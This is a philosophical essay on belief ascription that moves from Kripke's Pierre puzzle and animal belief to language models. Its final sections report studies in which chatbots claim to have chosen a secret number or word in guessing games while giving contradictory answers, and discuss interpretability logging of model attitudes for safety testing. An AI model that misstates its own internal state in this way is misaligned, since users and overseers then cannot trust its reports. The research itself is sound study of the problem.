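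Each condition excludes a way in which someone's words can fail to show what they believe. The speaker must be normal, meaning that he uses words with their standard meanings. Otherwise, a man who used "Cicero" only as a name for his dog could say "Cicero was bald" and be counted as having a belief about the Roman. Reflection excludes slips and passing confusions. Suppose someone assents to "Jones is a doctor" but not to "Jones is a physician". Either he doesn't understand one of the words or he could correct himself by thinking, and until he does, we can't use his answers to decide what he believes about Jones. Sincerity excludes lying, acting and irony, though it is a separate question whether a language model's output can be sincere. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, adds that the circumstances must be normal, since a hypnotised speaker might signal assent when she means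 to dissent.

The strengthened principle also treats a lack of assent as evidence, so it needs a condition about reticence. People keep quiet about their beliefs out of shyness, for secrecy or to avoid giving offence.

Pierre seems to meet all these conditions. He uses "Londres" as other French people do, and "London" as his neighbours do. He doesn't know that the two names refer to one city. But his neighbours don't know what the French call their city either, and nobody doubts that they speak English.

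### The contradiction, line by line

The table sets out the argument and the source of each line.

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "Londres est jolie" | the story |
| 2 | Pierre croit que Londres est jolie | line 1 and French disquotation |
| 3 | Pierre believes that London is pretty | line 2 and translation |
| 4 | Pierre sincerely and reflectively assents to "London is not pretty" | the story |
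| 5 | Pierre believes that London is not pretty | line 4 and disquotation |
| 6 | Pierre is not reticent, and has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty" | the story |
| 7 | Pierre does not believe that London is pretty | line 6 and strengthened disquotation |

Lines 3 and 5 credit Pierre with contradictory beliefs. Even if he is a leading logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction, he can't discover this one by logic alone, because he doesn't know that Londres is London. Lines 3 and 7 are worse, because in asserting both, *we* contradict ourselves about Pierre. No line relies on substitution, since that would require an identity statement as a premise and the argument has none.

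Kripke also gives a version in which Pierre says in France only that if New York is pretty, Londres is too. By the same principles, he now believes that if New York is pretty, so is London, and also that London is not pretty. Together these beliefs entail that New York is not pretty. Yet Pierre would commit a fallacy by drawing that conclusion, because for all he knows his two premises are about different cities.

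Every line is hard to reject. If we say that Pierre never believed that London is pretty, we put every French speaker's beliefs in doubt. Marie, who has never left France and says exactly what Pierre said, might also move to London one day. If we say that he used to believe it but no longer does, we imply that he has changed his mind, which he denies. Line 5 is just as hard to reject. Suppose an electric shock wiped out Pierre's French and all his memories of France. He would then be just like his neighbours, and we would say that he believes London is not pretty. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give him a new belief, so he must have had this one before the shock.

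A follower of Russell might answer that Pierre attaches different descriptions to "Londres" and "London", but Pierre could attach the same one to both. He may have learned in each language that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He can still avoid contradicting himself by supposing that "Angleterre" and "England" are two countries, each with its own palace.

### One language and one name

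Perhaps the mistake is to translate "Londres" as "London". If so, we would have to mix two languages and report that Pierre believes that *Londres* is pretty. The ban on translation would also have to cover more than names. Someone who learned "lapin" from animals in France and "rabbit" from animals in England might wonder whether these were two similar species, and might believe something about lapins that he denied about rabbits.

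Even a ban that drastic would fail, because the puzzle can arise within one language. Peter learns that "Paderewski" is the name of a famous pianist, and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, other people tell him about a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical and wrongly assumes that these are two men, so he assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". If we apply disquotation to each assent, we conclude that Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent and believes that Paderewski had no musical talent.

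Treating "Paderewski" as ambiguous in Peter's private dialect does not solve the puzzle. When he knew only about the pianist, he used the name as many other people do, and his later use would also have been ordinary if he had never heard of the pianist. Even if the name were ambiguous for him, we would still have to decide whether to report his words using our own "Paderewski", which was the original question.

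Translating "Londres" as "London" looks rather like swapping two names for one thing, and Kripke agrees that the steps are similar. Peter's case involves only one name, so it also removes the suspicion that the puzzle depends on such a swap.

This weakens the argument from Ruth's supposed contradiction to the failure of substitution. Kripke compares it to refuting a hypothesis in topology by using an inconsistent principle of set theory. Since the principle leads to contradictions without the hypothesis, the refutation gives us no reason to reject the hypothesis. He doesn't conclude that substitution is valid, and the same principles seem to prove it as well as disprove it. For example, Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah", and English translators render both as "Germany". If we translate a Hebrew belief report containing "Ashkenaz" into English and then back into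 Hebrew with "Germaniah", the translation principle guarantees that the report keeps its truth value. But a Hebrew speaker may assent to a sentence with one name and dissent from the same sentence with the other.

Kripke allows that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" may be a special case, because each name is associated with a time of day. But he has doubts about this too, because a parent who points at the bright light at dawn and tells a child "That is called 'Hesperus'" doesn't seem to have taught the child bad English.

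### Keeping both beliefs

Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, accepts lines 3 and 5 and also accepts that Pierre is consistent. He rejects the natural assumption that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" ascribes to Pierre a belief in the proposition that "London is pretty" expresses. On that assumption, the reports would ascribe to Pierre beliefs in two propositions that can't both be true in any possible world.

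Lewis describes a world in which the English have made Bristol beautiful and renamed it after a Sir Ogdred Londer. The French call it "Londres", and Pierre hears them praise it. London, meanwhile, has decayed into slums, and Pierre goes to live there. Everything he believes is true in this world, so he would not be surprised by what it is like if someone told him it was the real one. Yet London isn't pretty there. Lewis concludes that Pierre does not believe the proposition that London is pretty, although it is true to say "Pierre believes that London is pretty". His belief is about whatever city plays a certain role for him, in this case the one he heard about in France.

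An obvious objection is that the world with the beautiful Bristol does not fit Pierre's beliefs, because he believes that London is pretty and in that world it is not. Lewis replies with a dilemma. If the content of a belief depends only on what is in Pierre's head, that world does fit his beliefs. If it also depends on his relations to things outside his head, we have no reason to expect a good logician to notice when two of his beliefs conflict, and the puzzle disappears. The paper *Lewis's puzzle about singular belief-attribution* objects that Lewis's argument begs the question against his opponents on the second understanding. The dilemma still seems sound, but it leaves the second option open to anyone willing to say that Pierre contradicts himself.

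Lewis grants that he has no full solution, since he doesn't explain how a that-clause does specify a belief. One clear advantage of his reply is that it doesn't require the city to be real. In his variant, Pierre hears in France that Père Noël brings presents to all children, and in England that Father Christmas brings them only to good ones. Pierre concludes that good children get double.

Salmon says that Pierre contradicts himself. On his theory of guises, Pierre accepts the proposition that London is pretty under one guise and its negation under another. A common defence of this verdict, described in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, is that rational people often hold beliefs that conflict in ways only a Sherlock Holmes could work out. That doesn't quite fit Pierre, because Holmes's powers of deduction wouldn't help him either. Salmon's better answer, in *Illogical Belief*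 (1989), is to deny that a rational person who believes something will always be in a position to accept its trivial consequences. A person who takes one proposition in two ways without realising it may be unable to make even a simple inference.

Salmon keeps the simple form of disquotation and gives up the strengthened one. As with Ruth, Pierre's refusal to assent to "London is pretty" shows only that he withholds belief under one guise, so line 7 is false. Salmon defends the simple form by defining its terms:

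- A normal speaker would take each ordinary sentence to express the proposition that it does express.
- To reflect on a sentence is to consider it enough to interpret it in that way.
- Assent is sincere if it comes from the speaker's belief in the proposition she takes the sentence to express.

Given these definitions, disquotation follows by logic alone. But the last definition makes belief part of sincerity, so we need grounds for thinking that someone believes what she says before we can establish that her assent is sincere. This protects the principle from counterexamples but makes it less useful as a test of what people believe.

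### Reports that break down

Kripke offers no solution. He thinks Pierre's case lies in an area where our normal way of ascribing beliefs "is placed under the greatest strain and may even break down". The problem differs from Quine's doubts about translation, because Quine thought several incompatible translations might fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, whereas every answer about what Pierre believes seems wrong.

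Salmon takes Kripke to favour the view that the reports in lines 3 and 5 are neither true nor false. One objection is that "Lois believes that Superman can fly" would then be neither true nor false as well. Another is that a report that was true while Pierre lived in France would have stopped being true when he learned English, although he gave up no belief. Kripke himself raises much the same objection to saying that Pierre has changed his mind.

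A more cautious version is that we don't yet have principles that deal with such cases. We can still describe Pierre completely in other terms. He believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not. We can describe a language model that answers differently in two languages in a similar way. Kripke is right that these descriptions don't settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, but they are more informative than a yes or a no would be.

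### Belief as more than assent

The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus kept the simple view of names and blamed the puzzle on disquotation. In her view, assent to "p" shows belief only if it is possible that p. Olsson (2015), in *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality*, reports two of her reasons. The first is a parallel with knowledge. Just as what someone knows must be true, what someone believes must at least be possible. The second is her sense that, after learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus, she would say she had been wrong to think she ever believed they were different, rather than that she had given up that belief.

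Pierre would assent to "Londres is pretty and London is not". On the simple view of names this describes an impossibility, so by Marcus's principle he does not believe it. But each half describes something possible, so by the same principle he still believes each one, and lines 3 and 5 stand. Olsson objects that this leaves a perfectly rational man believing two things that can't both be true. Marcus accepted that people can have such pairs of beliefs, and denied only that they can believe the impossible combination. Brown (1991) argues in *Believing the impossible* that Marcus's defence, if it worked, would make us reject many ordinary belief reports. We would have to deny, for example, that a student who announces a counterexample to a proven theorem believes what he says.

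Marcus's deeper reason for separating belief from assent was that animals and small children have beliefs without having language. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, explains that for her, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's needs and circumstances. Assenting is only one such action. Someone who really believed an impossibility should behave in a wildly incoherent way, and Pierre doesn't. In her last paper on the subject, Marcus presented her claim as a proposal to revise the concept of belief rather than a description of it.

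Richard agrees that dispositions matter but thinks they depend on how a believer knows of a thing as well as on which thing it is. Pierre can sensibly save up for a holiday in Londres while grumbling about London, because what he learned in France guides his holiday plans and what he sees from his window guides his complaints.

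## A dog and a thermostat: ascribing beliefs to things that do not speak

Disquotation doesn't help with a creature that never assents to a sentence. We have to judge what it believes from what it does, as people routinely do. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the example of a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but turns aside just before reaching it and climbs a maple instead. The dog misses the turn, puts its front paws on the oak and barks up into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

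### The oldest tree in sight

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, was less sure. In an essay of 1982 he supposed that the oak was also the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether it might be the tree the cat had climbed in the last chase. That gives us three reports:

- The dog thinks that the cat went up that oak tree.
- The dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.
- The dog thinks that the cat went up the same tree as last time.

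With a person, one of these could be true and another false, and we could usually find out by asking. The dog's barking fits all three, so there may be no fact about which of them is right. Davidson thought this cast doubt on whether the dog has a belief at all, because he took opacity to be a sign that we are reporting a propositional attitude. If it makes no difference how we describe the tree, perhaps we are using "thinks" to report something other than a belief.

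A natural reply is to make the report relational and say that the dog thinks, of that oak tree, that the cat went up it. The position of "that oak tree" is now transparent, so we don't have to decide how the dog thinks of the tree. The dog can see and smell the tree, so it has the kind of causal connection to it that Ralph had to Ortcutt but not to the shortest spy. Davidson answered that even a relational report implies that the dog has some way of picking out the tree, and he could not see what it might be. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

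But we can learn more from the dog's behaviour than Davidson allowed. Although one chase can't distinguish between the three reports, several could. If the dog still barks at whichever tree the cat ran towards when an older tree is in view, age plays no part in its behaviour, and we have good reason to reject the second report as an account of how the dog thinks of the tree. Similar trials could test for place or smell. We might never find an English phrase that fits exactly, but we would rule some out.

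Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that even if beliefs and sentences are both opaque, it does not follow that believers need a language, because something else might explain the opacity of belief. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, for instance, held that thinking requires an internal system of symbols but not the ability to speak or understand speech.

### Canine concepts

Perhaps the dog has its own modes of presentation, and we don't know what they are. The philosopher David Armstrong took this view, which Stich examines in detail in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). Armstrong thought that when we say a dog believes his master is at the door, we mean that the dog has a belief made up of canine concepts. One picks out the man we call his master, another picks out the door, and a third applies to roughly the same pairs of things as our word "at". Discovering the belief's exact content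 might take animal psychologists generations.

Stich doubts that psychologists could specify what a dog believes. His example is Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone and then digs at the spot. Fido doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, and a well-flavoured plastic imitation would fool him. We wouldn't say that a person this ignorant had the concept of a bone. Even if psychologists found the exact combination of shapes, textures and chemicals that makes Fido react as he does to bones, we still couldn't report that he believes an object with those chemicals is in front of him, because only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that.

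Stich holds that we can say what someone believes about a subject only if they share a large part of our beliefs about it. Davidson held something similar, and asked whether the ancients who thought the earth was flat were really thinking of *this* earth, one of several cool bodies that circle a hot star. But someone may have a belief even when we can't find a that-clause to report it. Stich imagines a scientist of the distant future explaining a theory unlike anything we know. We could not state her beliefs in our terms, but it would be perverse to deny that she has any. We also have much the same reasons to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires in dogs as in people. If a man takes a beer from the fridge after seeing his wife put it there, we explain this by saying that he wanted a beer and thought it was in the fridge, and we explain Fido's digging in the same way.

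Stich thought that if we allow beliefs whose content we can't specify, we can't call them true or false. For Malcolm's dog, at least, this seems too pessimistic. "That oak", "the oldest tree in sight" and "the tree the cat climbed last time" all describe the same tree, and outside the belief report we can substitute one for another. The cat is up the maple, so it is not up that tree, however we describe it. We can therefore say that the dog is wrong without deciding how it thinks of the tree.

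Stich concluded that the ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs, and he ends with his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Under that concept, a belief must interact with perception and desire in the right way, and it must have a content that we can express. An animal's state can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

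The difficulty may come partly from expecting a belief's content to be structured like a sentence. *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001), a University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, recommends describing animals' beliefs in other ways, such as with possible worlds, which caused problems when applied to Ruth's beliefs about Venus. The dog's belief would then be true in worlds where the cat is up the thing in front of the dog, whatever that thing's age or name.

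Quine, who had suggested replacing propositions with sentences, thought that even a mouse afraid of a cat can be said to fear-true a certain English sentence. He called this "unnatural without being therefore wrong" and compared it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise. There were no clocks then, but the current did turn that way. The comparison shows that the description is in our words, but it is less helpful for choosing which words to use, because a current either turns clockwise or doesn't, while several English sentences may fit the mouse about equally well.

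### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Davidson had another argument, which would apply even if the dog's behaviour singled out one description of the tree. It has two steps:

1. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. Anything that has the concept of belief has a language.

Davidson relied on surprise for the first step. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and then I find the pocket empty. A loud noise could startle me whatever I believed, but to be surprised about the coin I must notice that my belief was false, and so have a belief about a belief. He thought that nothing could have a stock of beliefs without being open to this kind of surprise.

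He offered an analogy for the second step. Someone bolted to the ground can tell the direction of an object but not its distance, because judging distance takes two viewpoints. He suggested that, in the same way, we get the idea of a world independent of our beliefs by talking about it with someone else. He admitted he did not know how to show that language was the only way to get that idea.

Roskies argues that the answer depends on what "the concept of belief" means. It might mean the ability to pass a false-belief test, in which a child must work out, for example, where someone will look for a toy that was moved while they were away. Most children start to pass the usual versions at about four, but two- and three-year-olds plainly have beliefs, since they tell us about them. In that case, the first step is false. Some psychologists think infants can pass versions of the test that use no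 words. If they are right, the second step is false instead.

The concept might also be more modest, an understanding that things can differ from how one takes them to be. Here Roskies applies Davidson's own test, which is surprise. Infants who can't yet talk look longer at events that violate their expectations, so they seem able to be surprised without language. This evidence is inconclusive, because an infant might stare at an odd event without thinking that its earlier belief was false, as Davidson required. Still, he gave no independent reason to think that only speakers can have that thought, so his second step remains a conjecture.

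### Belief as what best explains behaviour

Davidson's doubts about animal belief are odd for a leading defender of interpretationism. As Roskies explains it, this is the view that a creature has beliefs because we can make sense of it as having them, and that its beliefs are the ones in the most coherent and charitable interpretation that predicts its behaviour well. On this view, there is no further fact about what the creature believes. We can interpret much of what dogs do in this way, and Roskies finds no good reason in the view itself to limit interpretation to speech.

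The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version. Suppose you want to predict a chess computer's next move. You could work it out from the physics of the circuits or the design of the program, but it is usually far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

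That seems to count far too many things as believers, since we could describe a thermometer as wanting to show the temperature. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett's answer is that treating a thing as a believer has to explain it *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. Davidson made a similar point about a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knew nothing about missiles might reasonably but wrongly explain its path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. The better explanation is that people with that desire designed the missile to move as it does. Davidson acknowledged that this is a poor argument against dogs having beliefs, since nobody designed dogs. Fellows still objects in *Animal Belief* that treating a dog as if it had beliefs may give the best explanation of what it does without showing that it has any.

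Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply interpretationism to language agents, programs that store observations, goals and plans as English sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do. It is hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the party, so interpretationism implies that the agent wanted to hold one. Researchers can also measure how well an ascription predicts behaviour, for instance by comparing a model's stated degree of belief with its choices.

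On this view, if two ascriptions are equally good at predicting everything the dog would do, no hidden fact makes one more correct than the other. The dog can have a belief about the oak even though the belief's content is less definite than any English sentence we use to report it.

### The thermostat's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs, though he admitted that he said so partly to provoke people. He ascribed to the thermostat three beliefs and one goal, that the room should be OK.

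| Temperature compared with the setting | What the thermostat believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| a degree above | "The room is too hot" | turns the heating off |
| within a degree either way | "The room is OK" | leaves the heating as it is |
| a degree below | "The room is too cold" | turns the heating on |

The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, historical events or even whether the heating is on, and it does not believe that it has any beliefs.

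McCarthy calls ascribing a belief to a machine *legitimate* if it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he found them handy when his house was too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, and the fault was a stuck valve. Ascribing beliefs helps more with a complicated program. We may be unable to observe its exact state, and a full simulation could be a billion times too slow, but "it believes that he has used up his quota" may be enough to find the fault.

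He also wanted a way to criticise ascriptions. Let B(s, p) mean that the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s. We could fill in B in many ways, and McCarthy prefers one on which:

- the beliefs include some of their own obvious consequences, and are as consistent as possible
- they change sensibly as new information comes in
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals
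- the machine believes what it asserts, unless we also give it a goal that involves lying
- we ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for what it does.

The last condition keeps us from giving beliefs to stones. It also counts against the report that Malcolm's dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, since a belief about the tree's age explains nothing further. When several ways of filling in B are reasonably good, McCarthy counts p as a belief only if all of them include it. He expected such cases to be rare, just as a long coded message hardly ever has two sensible solutions. But even his thermostat can be described in another way, as having one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he could not say which description was better.

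McCarthy did not claim that the thermostat understands "too cold". He wrote that the structure of that sentence is "a part of our language, not its". The same goes for "the room". If we moved the thermostat to the kitchen, its states would be about the kitchen, though nothing inside it would have changed except in response to the temperature. The thermostat is connected to a particular room but cannot think of it as one room rather than another.

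The American philosopher John Searle thought this was absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy gave him the three in the table, and Searle said he admired his courage. Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that mental states are about things because of the brain's causal powers, and that running a program is never enough by itself. Someone who knew no Chinese could sit in a room and produce sensible answers by following rules for matching Chinese symbols, without understanding a word. The example is about understanding language, so it does not directly rule out simpler beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions the possibility of a robot that has a dog's beliefs but does not understand language.

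McCarthy replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He meant only that some systems are easiest to describe as having beliefs, not that telephones and light switches have them. For example, if you tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it, the child knows what will happen.

This shows that the ascription is useful, but it is less clear that it passes McCarthy's test of legitimacy. If we learn that a person thinks the room is too cold, we expect him to put on a jumper, shut a window or complain, depending on what else he wants and believes, whereas the thermostat can do only one thing. The philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen have proposed four criteria for belief in animals. The first, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), is that the animal can use information flexibly. A thermostat fails this criterion,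 but Starzak and Newen think that chimpanzees, crows and some dogs meet all four.

### A log of what a machine thinks

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids much of this dispute by introducing "generalized propositional attitudes", which play some of the role of beliefs and desires but do not require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal, whether or not it believes or wants anything. These attitudes can also have contents that are not structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings.

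He wants researchers to interpret AI systems in these terms because a list of a system's active concepts leaves out too much. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And representing that some group is often refused loans is very different from having that as a goal.

Chalmers's main proposal is thought logging, which means building a second system to record the first one's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log lists the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important.

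Chalmers borrows a format for the log from David Lewis, in which each entry gives the attitude, its strength, the time and a sentence that expresses the attitude's content. Lewis wanted the content expressed both in the subject's language and in ours. Chalmers says that sentences in our language are plainly the most useful to us, but he allows that some contents may need a new notation.

Describing a belief in our own words can mislead readers, though. Suppose a safety tester is chatting with a model that is unaware it is being tested. The entry "believes that the tester wants a recipe" is true if read relationally, but a reader may well conclude that the model has recognized the test. A better entry would identify the person the belief is about and separately record that the model represents that person only as the user, which helps us predict what the model will do.

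The Othello-playing network that Chalmers discusses shows how researchers might find the second part. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to tell whether there was a black tile on a given square. When they altered the activity to indicate a white tile instead, the network's moves changed to match. But the network may not represent the tile as "a black tile". In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the simplest probes worked much better if they distinguished the tiles of the player about to move from the opponent's. When Black is about to move, "a black tile" and "a tile of the player about to move" pick out the same tiles, just as "that oak" and "the oldest tree in sight" pick out the same tree. On White's turn they pick out different tiles, so researchers can test which description the network uses.

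The content of an attitude may also depend on things outside the system. Many philosophers hold that nobody can have beliefs about water without some causal connection to water. If so, a log made only from a network's internal states would leave out part of what the network's attitudes are about. Chalmers suggests also giving the logging system facts about the environment, or falling back on descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

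This matters more for language models than for dogs. Malcolm's dog has its paws on the tree but has no words, so the doubt is about how it thinks of the tree. A language model has words for oaks and can tell us whether it accepts that the cat went up the oldest one. The dispute is about whether those words connect the model with any tree. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks that models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language, and that their words may inherit their meanings from the people who wrote the training text.

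## Guessing games and invented software packages: model outputs that no object answers to

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking questions with yes-or-no answers. If you ask a chatbot to be the player who thinks of the object, it will usually reply that it has thought of one. Two reports might fit this reply, and they differ in the same way as the two readings of "I want a sloop":

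∃x (the model has chosen x)

The model represents that ∃x (the model has chosen x)

Here x ranges over kinds of thing, such as elephants or canoes, because players choose a kind, not a particular canoe. The first report is true only if there is some kind that the model has chosen. The second can be true if the model merely treats the game as one in which it has made a choice.

Elephants and canoes exist, so if the first report is false, that is because the model has not settled on any of them. Conversely, when a model recommends a software package that does not exist, it has settled on a definite name, but nothing has that name.

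### A choice made at the reveal

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a model playing this game never commits to a single object. At each point, a set of objects fits the answers so far, and each new answer rules out a few of them. If the questioner gives up, the model names one that is left. Anyone can check this by resampling from just before the reveal, since the model may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) compares this with the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of the game, in which nobody chooses an object at the start.

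Suppose there are six objects to choose from:

| Question | Answer | Objects that fit all the answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | | cat, elephant, coin, bicycle, canoe, piano |
| Is it alive? | No | coin, bicycle, canoe, piano |
| Is it heavier than a cat? | Yes | bicycle, canoe, piano |
| Do people travel in it or on it? | Yes | bicycle, canoe |

The questioner now gives up and asks what it was. If the model gives "a bicycle" and "a canoe" equal probability, about half of the possible endings name the bicycle and half name the canoe. Either ending completes a game without a single wrong answer. Let R(e, x) mean "ending e names x". Then the first of these formulas is true and the second is false:

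∀e ∃x R(e, x)

∃x ∀e R(e, x)

Each ending names an object, but the endings don't all name the same one. If an honest person had chosen the canoe at the start, every ending would name it. A questioner who sees only one ending can't tell whether the object was chosen at the start.

Even the second formula would not show that the model had made a choice earlier. If the software always picks the most probable next fragment of text, it will name the same object every time it continues from this point. This does not require an earlier choice, just as someone who always answers "blue" when asked to name a colour need not have been thinking of blue beforehand. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the same point about models. The request for the reveal adds new text, so the answer shows which object the model ranks highest after processing the request, which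 may not be the one it ranked highest before.

A host's good play in a guessing game doesn't show that it has a number in mind. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studies a game in which the host picks a number with five different digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. The paper simulates a host that never fixes a number. For each guess, this host picks at random one of the numbers that still fit its earlier answers, scores the guess against that number and then discards it. Over 300 games, a simple solver averaged 5.92 guesses against this host, the same as against a host that had fixed its number at the start.

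Real assistants do much worse than that host. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode. In every game, it claimed to have picked a number, but its scores became contradictory somewhere between the fourth and the seventh. In one game, its first six scores ruled out every number except 73685. When the researchers guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were correct and in the right place. When they asked for its number at the end, it gave 34785, which contradicted five of its seven scores. In another game, it replied that it had forgotten the number. Five games on one account are too few for a precise failure rate, but they show that an assistant's claim to have picked a number is poor evidence that it has.

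### Experiments on hidden choices

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for a hidden choice without asking the model to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model picks its number before the question and answers honestly, its chance of answering "yes" to 4 is simply its chance of having picked 4. It must have picked exactly one of the ten, so:

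P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + ... + P(yes to 10) = 1

For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05, which means that they answered "no" to almost every guess. Any single "no" is unsurprising, since most guesses should be wrong, but a model that had really picked a number would have to answer "yes" to one of the ten. These models respond as if they are thinking of a number, yet deny that it is any of the ten.

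A few models had totals close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. A model that had chosen a number beforehand and answered honestly would have a total of 1, but a model could also reach 1 without choosing anything, by answering "yes" to each number, such as 7, about as often as people pick it. That version of GPT-4o probably came close by luck, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and zero when the range was 1 to 30.

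Huang and colleagues also counted contradictions in a longer game, in which the model compared its secret object with others by properties such as size and weight. GPT-4o answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, and the smaller GPT-4o mini never did. But contradictions in long games are weak evidence about whether the model has chosen anything, since a model can have an object and still compare it inconsistently. When the researchers told GPT-4o at every step which object it had, and also gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games.

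Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model's reports of its secret choice stayed the same during a guessing game. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly. After every turn, they asked in a copy of the conversation which item the model had selected, so that the question did not affect the main game, and they counted the turns on which the answer changed. In the number game, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns, although an automated judge found no contradictions in the model's answers to the other player. Across models, the rate in this game ranged from 17% for Seed-1.6 to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With named things, it ranged from 11% to 38%.

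Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief about its target, which assumes that the model had a target. A model can change its target from 3 to 7 only if it first chose 3, and whether it did is in doubt.

Shkolnikov tested the assumption on two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model received ten numbered options and instructions to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point the text is the same in every run. A model's internal state depends only on its weights and the text so far, so the state is also the same, and the model cannot have chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another. When Shkolnikov then asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options, and repeated questions produced the kind of drift that Luo and colleagues had reported. In a second version, the text included a statement that the model's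 secret choice was number 8. The models then gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to 8, and the drift almost disappeared.

The argument from identical states doesn't rule out that the instruction leads a model to settle on the same option every time, say 7, without writing it down. Shkolnikov's results count against this, because these models reported a choice very reliably when the text contained one. If a silent choice of 7 worked in the same way, nearly all the answers would have been 7. These two models, at least, seem not to have chosen anything.

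Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a more general result about any model that can use only the visible conversation. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. Suppose that "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the conversation so far, and the player asks about the letter Z. The right answer is "no" for "planet" and "yes" for "puzzle". But the model's input is the same either way, so its probability of answering "yes" is the same too. It therefore can't be guaranteed to answer correctly for both words. The proof doesn't show that such a model must contradict itself. The simulated host that never fixed a number also used only the visible game, and it never contradicted itself.

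In one experiment, researchers stop a game of hangman after four turns and copy the conversation. In one copy they ask for the word, and in the others they ask about five candidates, including the word the model gave in the first. To pass, the model must confirm that word and reject the other four. Four models with downloadable weights passed in only 2% to 12% of games when they had only the visible conversation.

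### Choices on a notepad and choices in the network

The same four models did far better when they could keep private notes. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and chat software often deletes it after the turn. When Baldelli and colleagues kept this reasoning in place, pass rates rose to between 82% and 98%. With a short private notepad that a separate step rewrote after each turn, the rates were between 76% and 100%. In another version the model edited its own notepad, and in one game it wrote "planet" there as the secret word. In that game the model had chosen a word, and a reader with access to the notepad could have identified it.

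A game played with Gemini 3 in November 2025 shows most clearly what happens when the software deletes the notes. On the first turn, the displayed summary of the model's reasoning recorded "GALAXY" as the secret word. On the next turn, the player asked whether the word contained an A. The new summary gave the secret word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. The model had chosen a word on the first turn, but that choice was gone by the second, and nothing in the visible conversation showed this.

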